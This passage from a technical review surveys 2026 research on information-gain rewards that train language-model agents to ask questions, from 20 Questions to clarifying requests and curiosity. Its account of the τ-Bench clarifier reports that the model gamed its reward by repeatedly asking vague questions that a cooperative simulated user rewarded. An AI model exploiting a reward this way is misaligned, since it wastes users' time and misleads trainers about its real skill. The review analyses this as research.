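| 7B | Animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7B | Plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14B | Animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14B | Plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

Training clearly helped the smaller model. The larger model's gains of 4.2 and 1.8 points are much less certain, because results varied by up to 3.6 points between rounds. The rounds also don't show how much a second training run would differ. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed for either model.

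ASIG beat BED-LLM on animals and lost to it on plants. The wins are weak evidence, because BED-LLM did far worse here than in its own paper. On the same 100 animals, BED-LLM had a 63% success rate with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Choudhury and colleagues' paper, but only 19.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Hartmann and colleagues' reimplementation. The scoring explains some of the gap, since Choudhury and colleagues checked the player's best guess after each turn without counting it as a question. But the unaided models scored almost the same in the two papers (8% and 7.6%), so the reimplementation may also have been weaker than the original.

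ASIG's advantage in speed is more certain. The trained model runs as fast as the untrained one, and 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM in these tests. The ratio depends on the implementation, since BED-LLM took only about 5.6 times as long as the unaided model in the timings from its own paper.

### Why the smaller model guessed sooner

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model named specific targets earlier in the game. In one game where the target was a fir tree, it narrowed the options to conifers and then tried pine, cedar, spruce and fir. The untrained model asked about sunlight, smell and patterned leaves, then asked about a maple in its last question. Training hardly changed how often the 14-billion-parameter model named specific targets.

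The outcome reward is the more likely cause of the earlier guessing. With 100 equally likely candidates and three turns left, three even splits would leave about 12 candidates but earn the worst possible outcome reward, because none of them names the target. Three blind guesses succeed only 3% of the time, yet they have a higher expected reward. By this formula, the best plan is one split followed by two guesses. The EIG reward favors splitting instead, giving an even split 1 bit and a guess at one of 100 candidates only 0.08 bits.

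A model can't win without naming the target, so guessing earlier isn't necessarily a fault. But because the trained model guesses earlier, the jump from 7.6% to 21.0% on animals could come from better questions, more willingness to guess, or both. Hartmann and colleagues counted guesses but didn't compare the average EIG of the questions before and after training. They also didn't train a model on the outcome reward alone for all 40 epochs, and they leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work. The experiment therefore shows that the training as a whole helped a small model, but not that the EIG reward contributed.

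### From guessing games to medical interviews

To test whether the training transferred, Hartmann and colleagues had the trained models play the doctor in MediQ, the simulated medical interview in which the doctor chooses when to stop asking questions and give an answer. They gave the models no medical training.

| Measure | 7B untrained | 7B ASIG | 14B untrained | 14B ASIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
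| Accuracy | 46.7% | 47.6% | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Accuracy when the model chose to answer | 50.1% | 51.8% | 64.6% | 63.0% |
| Overconfidence (committed to a wrong answer) | 36.1% | 33.4% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Underconfidence (kept asking when it could have answered correctly) | 10.6% | 11.7% | 16.5% | 16.4% |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that ASIG transfers well at 7 billion parameters and describe the larger model's results as mixed, but the reported results support a much weaker conclusion. The smaller model's accuracy rose by 0.9 points and the larger one's by 0.1, and the paper gives neither error bars nor the number of cases. If each version of a model had interviewed a separate set of 1,000 patients, chance alone could plausibly produce a four-point difference. Testing both versions on the same patients reduces this uncertainty, but a 0.9-point gain would still need much more evidence.

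The smaller model's drop in overconfidence, from 36.1% to 33.4%, is the most promising change, but it probably doesn't reflect better questions. In all four columns, accuracy minus underconfidence closely matches the share of cases in which the model chose to answer and was right. By that calculation, the smaller model chose to answer in about 72% of cases before training and 69% after, but the share in which it chose to answer and was right stayed at about 36% of all cases. The additional cases in which it held back after training were therefore mostly ones it would have got wrong.

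Hartmann and colleagues link this result to the more deliberate guessing in 20 Questions. But the 7-billion-parameter model had learned to commit earlier in that game. Carrying that habit into the interviews would more naturally have made it answer sooner, yet it committed less often. The larger model did answer slightly more often after training, and its overconfidence rose by 1.5 points, although this change too could be noise.

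### EIG or belief change as the reward

Hartmann and colleagues prefer EIG to ΔBelief-RL's reward because the probability of the right answer can change without a real gain in information. EIG takes account of how uncertain the reply to a question is and how clearly each hypothesis predicts it. It doesn't depend on the actual reply, so a wild guess gets the same EIG reward whether it is right or wrong. ASIG needs the right answer only for its outcome reward.

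These advantages depend on the model's hypotheses. If the target isn't among them, the calculation gives it no weight, and the reward can favour the wrong question. One of Hartmann and colleagues' sample games shows how this could happen. The target was a honey bee, and the untrained model spent its last fourteen questions on mammals, asking about horns, deer, pigs and camels, among others. If all its hypotheses were mammals, asking whether the animal was an insect would have an EIG of about zero, because every hypothesis predicts "no", while asking whether it had hooves could earn close to 1 bit. Training on that reward would encourage the model to keep asking questions that only distinguish one mammal from another.

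A belief-change reward would handle this case better because it measures the probability of "honey bee" directly, even if the model would never have listed it, and a "yes" to the insect question should raise that probability. Checking hypotheses against earlier answers doesn't solve the problem, because each "no" about one kind of mammal leaves other mammals that still fit. Asking the model for a varied list helps more. The trained model in the sample game first asked whether the animal was a mammal and found the honey bee in 11 questions, so the problem didn't stop it from learning to start broadly.

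EIG also takes more computation than a belief change. The calculation is manageable when the only answers are "yes" and "no", but much harder when a reply can be a paragraph or the contents of a file, which is why Choudhury and colleagues limited their film questions to multiple choice.

Hartmann and colleagues didn't train a model with a belief-change reward, so their case against it rests on theory. Their plant names come from ΔBelief-RL's word list, but the two studies used different models and referees, so their scores aren't comparable. A fair test would train the same model on the same games under three rewards: outcome alone, outcome plus EIG, and outcome plus belief change. It would also need targets that the model rarely thinks of by itself, because the EIG and belief-change rewards should differ most on those.

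## Learning when a clarifying question is worth asking, 2026

Unlike a player of 20 Questions, whose whole job is to ask, an agent told to book a flight next week must choose between guessing the details and taking up the user's time with questions. Language models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examined 300 sessions of long office tasks, in which GPT-5.2 asked its user something in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less often, in 3% of its sessions compared with Claude's 11%, although the two models differ in many other ways.

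*LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing details, counts three kinds of excessive questioning: repeated questions, questions the request already answers, and sets of three or more questions that bring too little improvement for their number. An information-gain reward discourages the first two because their answers add no information. It can't directly detect the third, because a question can reduce uncertainty a lot and still not be worth the user's time.

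### More information, less value

Suppose a user's request could reflect any of four equally likely goals, and the agent can either delete a folder of old drafts or leave it alone. Deleting the folder earns 1 point if the user has any of the first three goals and loses 3 points if the user has the fourth. Leaving it alone earns 1 point for the fourth goal and nothing for the others.

If the agent doesn't ask a question, it earns an average of 0 from X and 0.25 from Y, so it should choose Y. Now suppose it can ask one question first.

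| Question | EIG (bits) | Expected payoff after the answer | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it one of goals 1 and 2, or one of goals 3 and 4? | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Is it goal 4? | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Is it goal 1? | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

After the even split, the agent earns 1 point with X if the goal is 1 or 2. If the goal is 3 or 4, X would lose 1 point on average, so the agent chooses Y and earns 0.5, which brings the overall average to 0.75. Asking about goal 4 gains less information than the even split, but it always lets the agent choose the right action. Asking about goal 1 gains as much information as asking about goal 4 but is worth only a third as much.

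The value of information also depends on how much of the user's time a question takes. If answering takes time worth 0.6 points, the agent should still ask about goal 4, but not the question with the highest EIG. Once the user rules out goal 4, the agent should stop asking, because no answer could change its choice of X. An agent that follows EIG would continue, since three goals remain, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

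### Crediting replies that change the next action

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward a question according to how much the reply changes what the agent does next. Unlike the belief-change rewards, this doesn't require the trainer to know the right answer. The training code takes the next action that the agent actually wrote and calculates its probability twice, once with the real reply in the conversation and once with "No information found" in its place:

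r = (1/L) Σ [log P(token | history, reply) − log P(token | history, placeholder)]

The sum is over the L tokens of the agent's next action. If a user replies that they are leaving from Boston and the agent then searches for flights from Boston, the tokens of that search are far more probable with the reply than without it, so the agent gets a reward for asking the question.

This comes closer to the value of information than EIG does, because a fact that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour gets no reward. After the agent in the example has ruled out the fourth goal, it will choose X whatever it hears, so InfoPO doesn't reward further questions. But the reward ignores how much is at stake. Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between reply and action, meaning the number of bits the reply reveals about what the agent will do. If the agent acts immediately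 after one answer, the even split leads it to choose X and Y equally often, which gives 1 bit. Asking about goal 4 leads it to choose X three times in four, which gives 0.81 bits, so InfoPO still rewards the less valuable question more.

The proof compares the agent's action with its average behaviour over all the replies it might have received, whereas the reward uses the placeholder reply "No information found". This difference could encourage needless questions. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation and the user always replies "Yes, go ahead". The reply carries no information because it never varies, but the question still earns a reward if the agent would have hesitated after the placeholder.

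A second theorem gives a minimum for the total reward when the agent has to name one of M equally likely goals and may fail with probability δ:

total ≥ log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. For four goals and a 90% success rate, the minimum is 1.37 bits. The theorem seems to need an extra condition, though. Imagine an agent that always asks the same two questions, each of which halves the goals, and then names the right one. It never fails, so its total should be at least 2 bits. But the first reply doesn't change its next action, which is the fixed second question, so the total is only 1 bit. The same gap affects training, since a reply that the agent uses several turns later earns its question little credit. In practice, an agent often mentions a reply in its next message, which would recover some of the credit.

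Kong and colleagues combine this reward with GRPO's outcome reward. Advantage collapse, in which all the attempts at a task (five here) score the same, initially affected 31% to 42% of groups on two of their three benchmarks and 76% to 81% on the third. The team therefore weights the information gain by

β / (1 + exp(s/T))

where s is the standard deviation of the group's outcome scores, and β and T are constants. When the scores are identical, the weight is β/2, and it shrinks toward zero as they spread out. This is called the gate.

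The benchmarks were UserGym (eight kinds of conversation, including travel planning and persuasion), ColBench (writing code with a user) and τ²-Bench (customer service with tools). GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in training. The table shows scores averaged over all tasks. Most tasks are scored from 0 to 1, but one task's score can exceed 1.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
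| Best of three earlier reinforcement-learning methods | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Information gain only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Both rewards, no gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |

InfoPO beat the best earlier method by 11% with the larger model and 16% with the smaller one. (The abstract gives 14% to 16%.) Without the gate, nearly all of this advantage disappeared, so information gain seems to have helped mainly when the gate limited it to groups that the outcome reward couldn't rank. Training on information gain alone left the smaller model slightly worse than no training at all.

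The gate also affected what the agents asked. With it, 59% of the turns in the top tenth for information gain contained questions about specific task details, and 12% contained generic open questions. Removing it made generic questions much more common and conversations longer. On UserGym and ColBench, the full method first increased the number of turns and later reduced it, and the rewards became concentrated in the first few turns as the agents learned to ask early and then act.

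On τ²-Bench, where uninformative groups were most common, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate was only about 1 percentage point higher than with the best earlier method. The model succeeded on fewer than one task in five with either method, so it probably struggled with much more than working out what the customer wanted.

### A separate model that decides when to interrupt

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a second model to ask questions for it. It uses τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. After each of the agent's tool calls, the second model, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model called the clarifier, reads the conversation and either asks the customer one question or does nothing.

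Its reward is a belief-change reward in which the hidden answer is the customer's whole request, written out in plain words:

R = average log P(token of the request | history, question, reply) − average log P(token of the request | history)

The model in training calculates both probabilities, and the averages are over the tokens of the request.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray leather ones. Asking whether they still want the exchange lowers the average log probability from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how they want to pay gets a gift card number and raises the average to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. Staying silent earns 0, so the clarifier should speak only when it expects the reply to help. But the formula doesn't account for the customer's time, so a question that helps very slightly still earns more than silence.

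In early experiments, the clarifier learned to ask repeatedly whether there was any additional information, and the cooperative simulated customer responded by revealing the next part of the request. Huang and colleagues' reward for uncovering hidden sentences also did not penalize vague questions. Deng and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the user simulator instead of the reward. During training, their simulated customer answered vague questions with "No, that's all". They used the ordinary simulated customer for testing.

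They tested the clarifier with five agents, from Qwen3-8B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper reports that average success rose 3.7 percentage points, from 23.6% to 27.3%, while the average number of steps per task rose by 0.3. But the five results it lists average 27.0%, a gain of 3.4 points. The change in steps varied widely between agents, with one needing 4.5 fewer steps and another 4.2 more.

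Success rose by 1.4 points on shop tasks and 5.4 points on airline tasks, although the clarifier had trained only on shop tasks. The airline gain is limited evidence of transfer because there were only 50 airline tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2's improvement on six of them accounts for almost half of the gain.

The team also compared rewards, using Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Clarifier | Shop tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Clarification turns per task |
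|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on belief after the reply only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the change in belief | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the customer explains everything at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

Deng and colleagues take the poor result for "belief after the reply only" as evidence that the reward needs to subtract the earlier belief. This is puzzling, because their training method, a variant of GRPO, compares several candidate questions at the same point in a conversation. The earlier belief is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The two rewards should have taught the same behaviour, unless the team scored silence differently in the two runs. If they didn't, the 5-point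 gap in average success reflects variation between training runs, and it is twice the gain over having no clarifier.

The drop from 4.2 to 1.3 clarification turns is more convincing, since every kind of training reduced the number of turns and this reward reduced it most. In a separate test that varied the limit on clarification, success rose at first as the limit increased, then levelled off or fell. The team suggests that excess conversation distracts the agent.

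Even when the customer explained everything at the start, the agent failed at about four tasks in five (last row of the table), so there was little to gain from asking questions. In one failure, a customer wanted a better cabin for up to $600 but didn't make clear whether this limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked, but only after the agent had made the upgrade. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that information about the goal helps most when it arrives about 10% of the way through a task, while GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average.

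### Separate rewards for how to ask and when

InfoPO and the clarifier learn to avoid unnecessary questions only indirectly, from rewards for useful replies. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward this restraint directly in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* Their main dataset, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial tables, and annotators have marked which are ambiguous. In one example, the user asks for an operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that answers immediately has to guess the year. An untrained model that asks "Could you provide more context?" gets no new information, because the simulated user just repeats the question. The trained model asks which period the user means.

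The method, CIGAsk, scores each clarifying question with

IG = log P₀(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P₀(right answer | conversation without the reply)

where P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model, which never changes during training. The code limits IG to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. The final answer earns its F1 score, and a second bonus depends on whether the model asked anything at all:

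| Request | Asks at least once | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

This bonus favors asking. On an ambiguous request, asking scores 0.6 higher than not asking, and on a clear one it scores 0.3 lower. To maximize the bonus alone, a model should ask whenever a request is more than one-third likely to be ambiguous. GRPO weakens this effect because it divides rewards by each group's spread. Questions after the first don't affect the bonus, although the model can ask up to three.

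Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GPT-4o as the user. The F1 scores below are out of 100.

| Version | F1, all requests | F1 when the model asked | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No information gain | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No ambiguity bonus | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
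| Neither | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Both, but the model in training calculates IG | 60.7 | 35.9 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The ambiguity bonus taught the model to ask. The information-gain reward made its questions more useful but, when combined with the bonus, also made the model ask about a larger share of clear requests. The combination is still a big improvement on prompting the untrained model to decide for itself whether to ask, which led it to ask questions on 41% of clear requests and only 33% of ambiguous ones.

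Because most requests in PACIFIC are clear, even a 26% rate means many needless questions. If 16% of the test requests are ambiguous, as in the dataset as a whole, about six in ten of the conversations in which the model asked something didn't need a question. The same training led to less needless asking in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. About one in six of the conversations in which it asked something didn't need a question. All of these results come from single training runs, so the difference could be due to the model or to luck.

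### Why CIGAsk freezes the scoring model

When the model in training also calculates the reward, the reward for the same question can change as the weights change. Suppose the model initially gives the right figure a probability of 30% without the user's reply and 90% with it. The reward is log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. After some training, the model might guess the year better and give the figure 60% without the reply and still 90% with it, which lowers the reward to 0.41. If training instead makes the model worse at answering without help, the rewards for its questions rise although the questions haven't improved. A frozen scorer gives the same conversation the same reward throughout training.

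In the comparison above, letting the model calculate its own reward lowered F1 to 60.7, well below the 74.4 it reached with no information-gain reward. But IGPO, InfoPO and the τ-Bench clarifier also let the model in training calculate the reward, and all three improved, so drift doesn't always ruin training. The comparison included only one run of each version, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

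One drawback of freezing is that the frozen copy may fail to recognise evidence that the trained model has learned to use. Freezing also doesn't protect the reward from bad replies. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user, F1 fell to 67.7 and the agent asked about fewer than half of the ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues read eight of this simulator's replies and found only one that fitted what the user was supposed to mean. A 7-billion-parameter simulator got all eight right, and training with it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o.

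The team retrained the model for the two other sets of ambiguous questions, though they describe the method as transferring across datasets. In a stricter test, the model trained on PACIFIC asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of general-knowledge questions from two unfamiliar datasets. This is evidence that it doesn't ask about everything, but not that it asks well on new kinds of task.

Ambiguity labels are also expensive to collect. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) produces them automatically by having several language models answer the same request and measuring the entropy of their answers, grouped by meaning. If the answers differ enough, the request probably needs clarification. Models can also disagree because a clear question is hard, so a separate model judges whether the request is missing something, and another settles any conflict. The system then chooses the question whose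 simulated reply most reduces the disagreement. Like Wan and colleagues' certainty reward, this measure doesn't check whether the answer is right.

### Calculating the value of a question

Instead of training a model to ask, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, calculate the value of each question during the conversation. Their system, REVOIR, uses an unmodified language model in four steps:

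1. The model lists five things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings become probabilities.
2. It proposes five questions and simulates the user's reply to each one under each meaning.
3. After each simulated reply, it updates the probabilities, writes the answer it would then give, and scores that answer against the possible meanings.
4. It compares the best question with answering immediately, and asks only if

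expected payoff after the reply − cost of the question − cost of the reply > expected payoff of answering now

The four-goal example applies this rule with known payoffs, but REVOIR has to estimate them using the model's own judgement of how good an answer would be.

An appendix shows how EIG fits into this rule. Suppose the payoff is log b, where b is the probability the agent gives to the user's true goal. As with the logarithmic belief-change reward, the average payoff is then minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs, both before and after a reply. If asking carries no penalty and acting brings no new information, the advantage of asking equals the question's EIG. In the four-goal example, the average payoff starts at −2 bits and rises to −1 after the even split or −1.19 after asking about goal 4. The two questions are therefore worth 1 and 0.81 bits, which reverses their ranking by real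 payoffs. An agent that maximises EIG acts as if its whole task were to learn the goal and the user's time had no value.

The same team tested this difference with REIGN, a version of REVOIR that rewards certainty instead of the payoff but keeps the costs. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini played the user and graded the answers. In a small check, when people preferred one of two answers, their choice matched its scores in 41 of 57 cases. The user sets a word budget for each message. Messages within the budget have no cost, and the cost of longer ones rises to 1 at twice the budget. The table shows the average number of questions and the answer score, out of 100, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

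| Words per message, agent and user | REVOIR: questions, score | REIGN: questions, score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 1.9, 53.7 | 2.0, 52.6 |
| 250 and 125 | 4.4, 55.1 | 6.9, 52.3 |
| 400 and 200 | 5.6, 55.3 | 9.1, 53.6 |

REVOIR scored higher at all seven budgets in this test, and with generous budgets it asked far fewer questions. Its advantage in accuracy was small, though, and when users could correct a wrong answer, REIGN's best score was slightly higher (57.7, compared with 56.9 for REVOIR). REIGN used 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation in that setting, while REVOIR used 3.6. The evidence is stronger that using value instead of information helps the agent learn when to stop asking questions.

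If an agent can be corrected, a wrong answer also gives it information, which changes whether a question is worth asking. REVOIR adjusted for this. When correction was possible, it asked 1.0 question instead of 1.9 at the tightest budget and 2.6 instead of 5.6 at the loosest. REIGN asked about as many questions with correction as without it.

Simple prompting was a stronger competitor to REVOIR than REIGN was in one respect. When the same Llama model reasoned in writing and chose whether to ask, it scored 54.1 with 3.8 questions and processed about 2,600 tokens per conversation, while REVOIR scored 54.4 with 4.0 questions and processed 16,800 tokens. Larger prompted models asked very few questions and scored lower than REVOIR, and GPT-5.4-mini asked even fewer when given more room to reason.

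Some ambiguous requests don't need a clarifying question. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film. With that model, direct answers of this kind scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The grading favoured this approach because it didn't penalise length, but a slightly longer answer may well be less trouble for a user than another round of conversation.

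A second task involved cooking in a simulated kitchen for someone with unstated preferences. REVOIR with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The team didn't report REIGN's results on this task, so the improvement may come more from REVOIR's planning in general than from its use of value instead of EIG.

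In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task. Its lead was largest, up to 1.36 points of utility, when asking a question carried a high penalty.

A trainer could try to build this calculation into training, as ASIG did with EIG, but that would require numerical values for the payoffs and the user's time. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) assigns values to payoffs in a test for agents by turning each decision into an optimisation problem. The value of a hidden fact is how much worse the agent's plan can turn out if the agent never learns that fact. The test also includes hidden facts that don't change the best plan. An agent trained only to reduce its uncertainty would have no reason to avoid asking about them.

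## A skill, curiosity or a drive: the dispute in 2026

A model trained with an information-gain reward could learn any of three things. One is the skill of gathering information well when a task needs it. Another is curiosity in the technical sense, which is choosing actions to improve its own predictions. The last is a drive to seek information even when no task calls for it. Researchers often call all three "curiosity", although they would show up in different behaviour.

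| Claim | Behaviour that would show it | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The agent asks better questions and succeeds more often when information is missing, including on unfamiliar tasks | It asks just as much when nothing is missing |
| Curiosity | Between two actions of equal use to the task, it takes the one it can learn more from | It has no preference, or prefers whatever is least predictable, even if that is only noise |
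| Drive | It keeps looking for information when the request is complete, and gives up time or reward to get it | It stops when the task is done, unless someone tells it to explore |

BED-LLM, the program that plays 20 Questions by calculating EIG, is an example of curiosity without a drive. It picks each question for what the answer will reveal, but it does nothing once the game ends. An agent could have a drive without much skill, such as one that opened every file in a folder and used none of them. Nearly all the experiments with information-gain rewards measured success, number of turns or question quality on tasks where there was something to find out, so they are almost only evidence about skill.

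### Five conditions for a curious agent

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore by sampling and are not curious. After training, a language model is a fixed function that turns a text into probabilities for the next token. Developers can make it choose unlikely tokens more often, generate many answers and keep the best, or add documents to its context (the text it can read at once). These methods change the function's input or how a program selects from its output, but not the function itself. In a curious system, by contrast, a component that predicts the environment has to improve during the episode.

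That predictor could be the language model, a separate network or a list of hypotheses in plain English. The paper sets five conditions for the whole system. The first four define curiosity about a given subject, and the fifth applies to agents that also choose the subject.

| Condition | What it requires | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The system predicts how the environment will respond to its actions | Get a prediction before each action and score it against what happens |
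| Update from interaction | Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of a control agent that didn't get the observations |
| Act to learn | It chooses actions where it expects its predictions to improve | Among actions of similar value to the task it prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when the curiosity signal is switched off |
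| Retain the improvement | What it learned stays available after the original observations leave the context | Its predictions survive a reset that keeps its stored memory, but not one that wipes it |
| Choose what to investigate | It decides for itself what is worth predicting | None |

The paper's example is an agent that studies a new material. If the agent only samples, it generates varied hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent predicts the result of each experiment under each hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment, and uses the result to plan the next experiment. This is essentially Lindley's idea of choosing experiments by expected information gain.

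These conditions exclude bonuses that depend only on a model's own output. CDE, for example, rewards a model for giving an answer to which it assigned a low probability, regardless of how the environment responds. A model can earn this bonus by phrasing a familiar solution in an unusual way. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such bonuses are useful, for instance in widening a search, and object only to calling them curiosity. The same criticism applies to CD-RLHF.

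Amayuelas and colleagues also exclude Reflexion and Voyager, two well-known systems that store what they have learned. Reflexion keeps notes on past failures and Voyager builds a library of reusable code, but neither makes predictions that it scores against the environment, so neither can choose actions to improve its predictions. They find that systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve don't meet the fifth condition, because people define the problem these systems work on.

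Three systems come closest to the paper's standard. SENSEI trains a world model and explores where that model is most uncertain. AutoDiscovery prompts a language model for its confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and favors similar hypotheses in its search when that confidence changes a lot. WorldLLM is the text-game system that writes rules in plain English.

WorldLLM is an awkward example because its explorer did best when rewarded for prediction error. Amayuelas and colleagues accept prediction error as one measure of where an agent expects to improve, but also describe the noisy TV problem. That problem can't arise in WorldLLM's game, which has no randomness, but in a noisier environment an agent could meet their condition as written without learning anything. The explorer is also a very small network, so WorldLLM shows only that a system containing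 a language model can be curious, not that the language model itself is.

### In-context learning, tools and weight updates

The most serious objection to the paper is that language models do learn from their context during an episode. An agent's predictions can improve as it reads the results of its actions, without any change to its weights, and some researchers interpret this as approximate Bayesian updating. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this can meet the conditions on predicting and updating, but deny that it meets the other two, because the agent still chooses actions for the sake of the task and loses what it learned when the context fills up.

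The problem of retention seems easy to fix. An agent with access to files can write down what it learned and read it later, as LaMer's agent does between attempts, and stored memory counts under the paper's definition. It is also doubtful that retention belongs in the definition. A person who can't form new memories can still wonder what is behind a door, even though forgetting makes that curiosity less useful.

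Whether current agents are curious therefore depends mainly on whether they act to learn. BED-LLM appears to meet this condition with an unmodified language model, since ordinary code picks the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG) according to the model's own predictions. This fits the paper's framework, which judges whole systems, but the general claim that current agents aren't curious then seems too broad. Most agents may just lack a fairly simple program around the model.

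Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with an environment by running commands and reading the output. The paper replies that interaction isn't enough unless it measurably improves a prediction, and cites Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents ignore solutions they come across. But Engländer and colleagues measured whether agents used a file or command they had seen, and didn't measure predictions. An agent could learn a lot from listing a folder and still ignore one file in it, so their result is only weak evidence about whether agents update their predictions.

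A third objection is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. The reply is that ordinary training updates the weights between episodes and stops before people use the model, so it can't revise a prediction in response to what the agent has just seen. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that meta-reinforcement learning, which LaMer uses, complicates this reply because it trains a model to adapt within an episode.

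ΔBelief-RL and ASIG calculate information gain only during training. Afterwards, the model may still estimate internally what each question would reveal, or it may just have a habit of asking the kinds of questions that used to score well. Nobody can tell which from the design. For such systems, the paper concludes that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which leaves open whether they have it.

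The proposed test for acting to learn would need to change here, since a trained model has no curiosity signal to switch off. Researchers could compare the model with a copy trained the same way but without the information-gain reward. They could also change which questions are informative, for example by telling a 20 Questions player that the person answering knows nothing about biology and would have to guess if asked whether the target is a mammal. A player with a fixed habit would probably ask about mammals anyway, while one that estimates information gain should ask something else.

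### Rewarding the progress of a frozen learner

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trained agents to act in order to learn, with no other task, and used in-context learning to measure their progress. They first trained a network to predict observations across many randomly generated environments, then froze its weights. The network's predictions still improve within an episode as its context fills up. A second network, the policy, chooses the actions and earns a reward for observations that improve those predictions. The older method measured learning progress by retraining a world model after each observation, which takes far more computation.

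They compared ordinary surprise with two measures of progress:

repeat reward = log P(observation, if the network had already seen it) − log P(observation)

future reward = Σ [log P(later observation | full history) − log P(later observation | history without this observation)]

The sum covers the rest of the episode. A coin toss scores zero on average under either measure, because seeing it doesn't help predict a repeat of the same toss or any later one.

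The ideal reward would equal the EIG of each observation about the environment's hidden rules. The paper proves that no reward built from a limited number of the frozen network's predictions can do this, on average, in every environment where actions change what happens next. For the future reward, the average works out as

EIG + (what the observation reveals about the very next one, for someone who knows the rules) − (what it would still reveal about the rules after all the later observations)

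The middle term credits the agent with learning that hasn't happened. An agent that sees an open door can easily predict that the door will be open a moment later, but it has learned nothing about how doors work.

This term disappears when each action is a separate experiment on something fixed, as in 20 Questions, where asking about the animal doesn't change it. On average, the future reward is then at most EIG, and the repeat reward is at least EIG.

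The last term also disappears, but only in long episodes. In short ones, it can reverse the ranking of questions. Consider a game with eight animals and three questions. Three different questions that each split the animals evenly can identify the right one. Each answer gains 1 bit, but it would still reveal 1 bit after the other two, so all three questions earn zero. Asking "Is it a mammal?" three times earns 1 bit, because the first answer determines the other two. If the game continues, later answers confirm what the earlier ones revealed, and the good questions get full credit. This example follows from the formula, and Elmoznino and colleagues report no such failure in their experiments.

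The team tested the rewards on three problems: mapping an unknown function from noisy measurements, breaking codes in Mastermind, and discovering how potions transform stones in a game called Alchemy. In the ordinary versions of Mastermind and Alchemy, an agent rewarded for surprise did well. The team then added noise to each game. In Mastermind, for example, the game replaced one colour with a random one before scoring the guess. The agent rewarded for surprise then did worse than one acting at random, while both measures of progress still worked. In the function problem, where some regions were noisier than others, agents rewarded for progress matched an agent trained directly on how well it had learned the function.

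These agents learned to act to improve their predictions, which Amayuelas and colleagues find that language-model agents fail to do. But they were small transformers trained separately for each problem. Their only possible actions were queries, so the experiments can't show whether they would have chosen information over something else.

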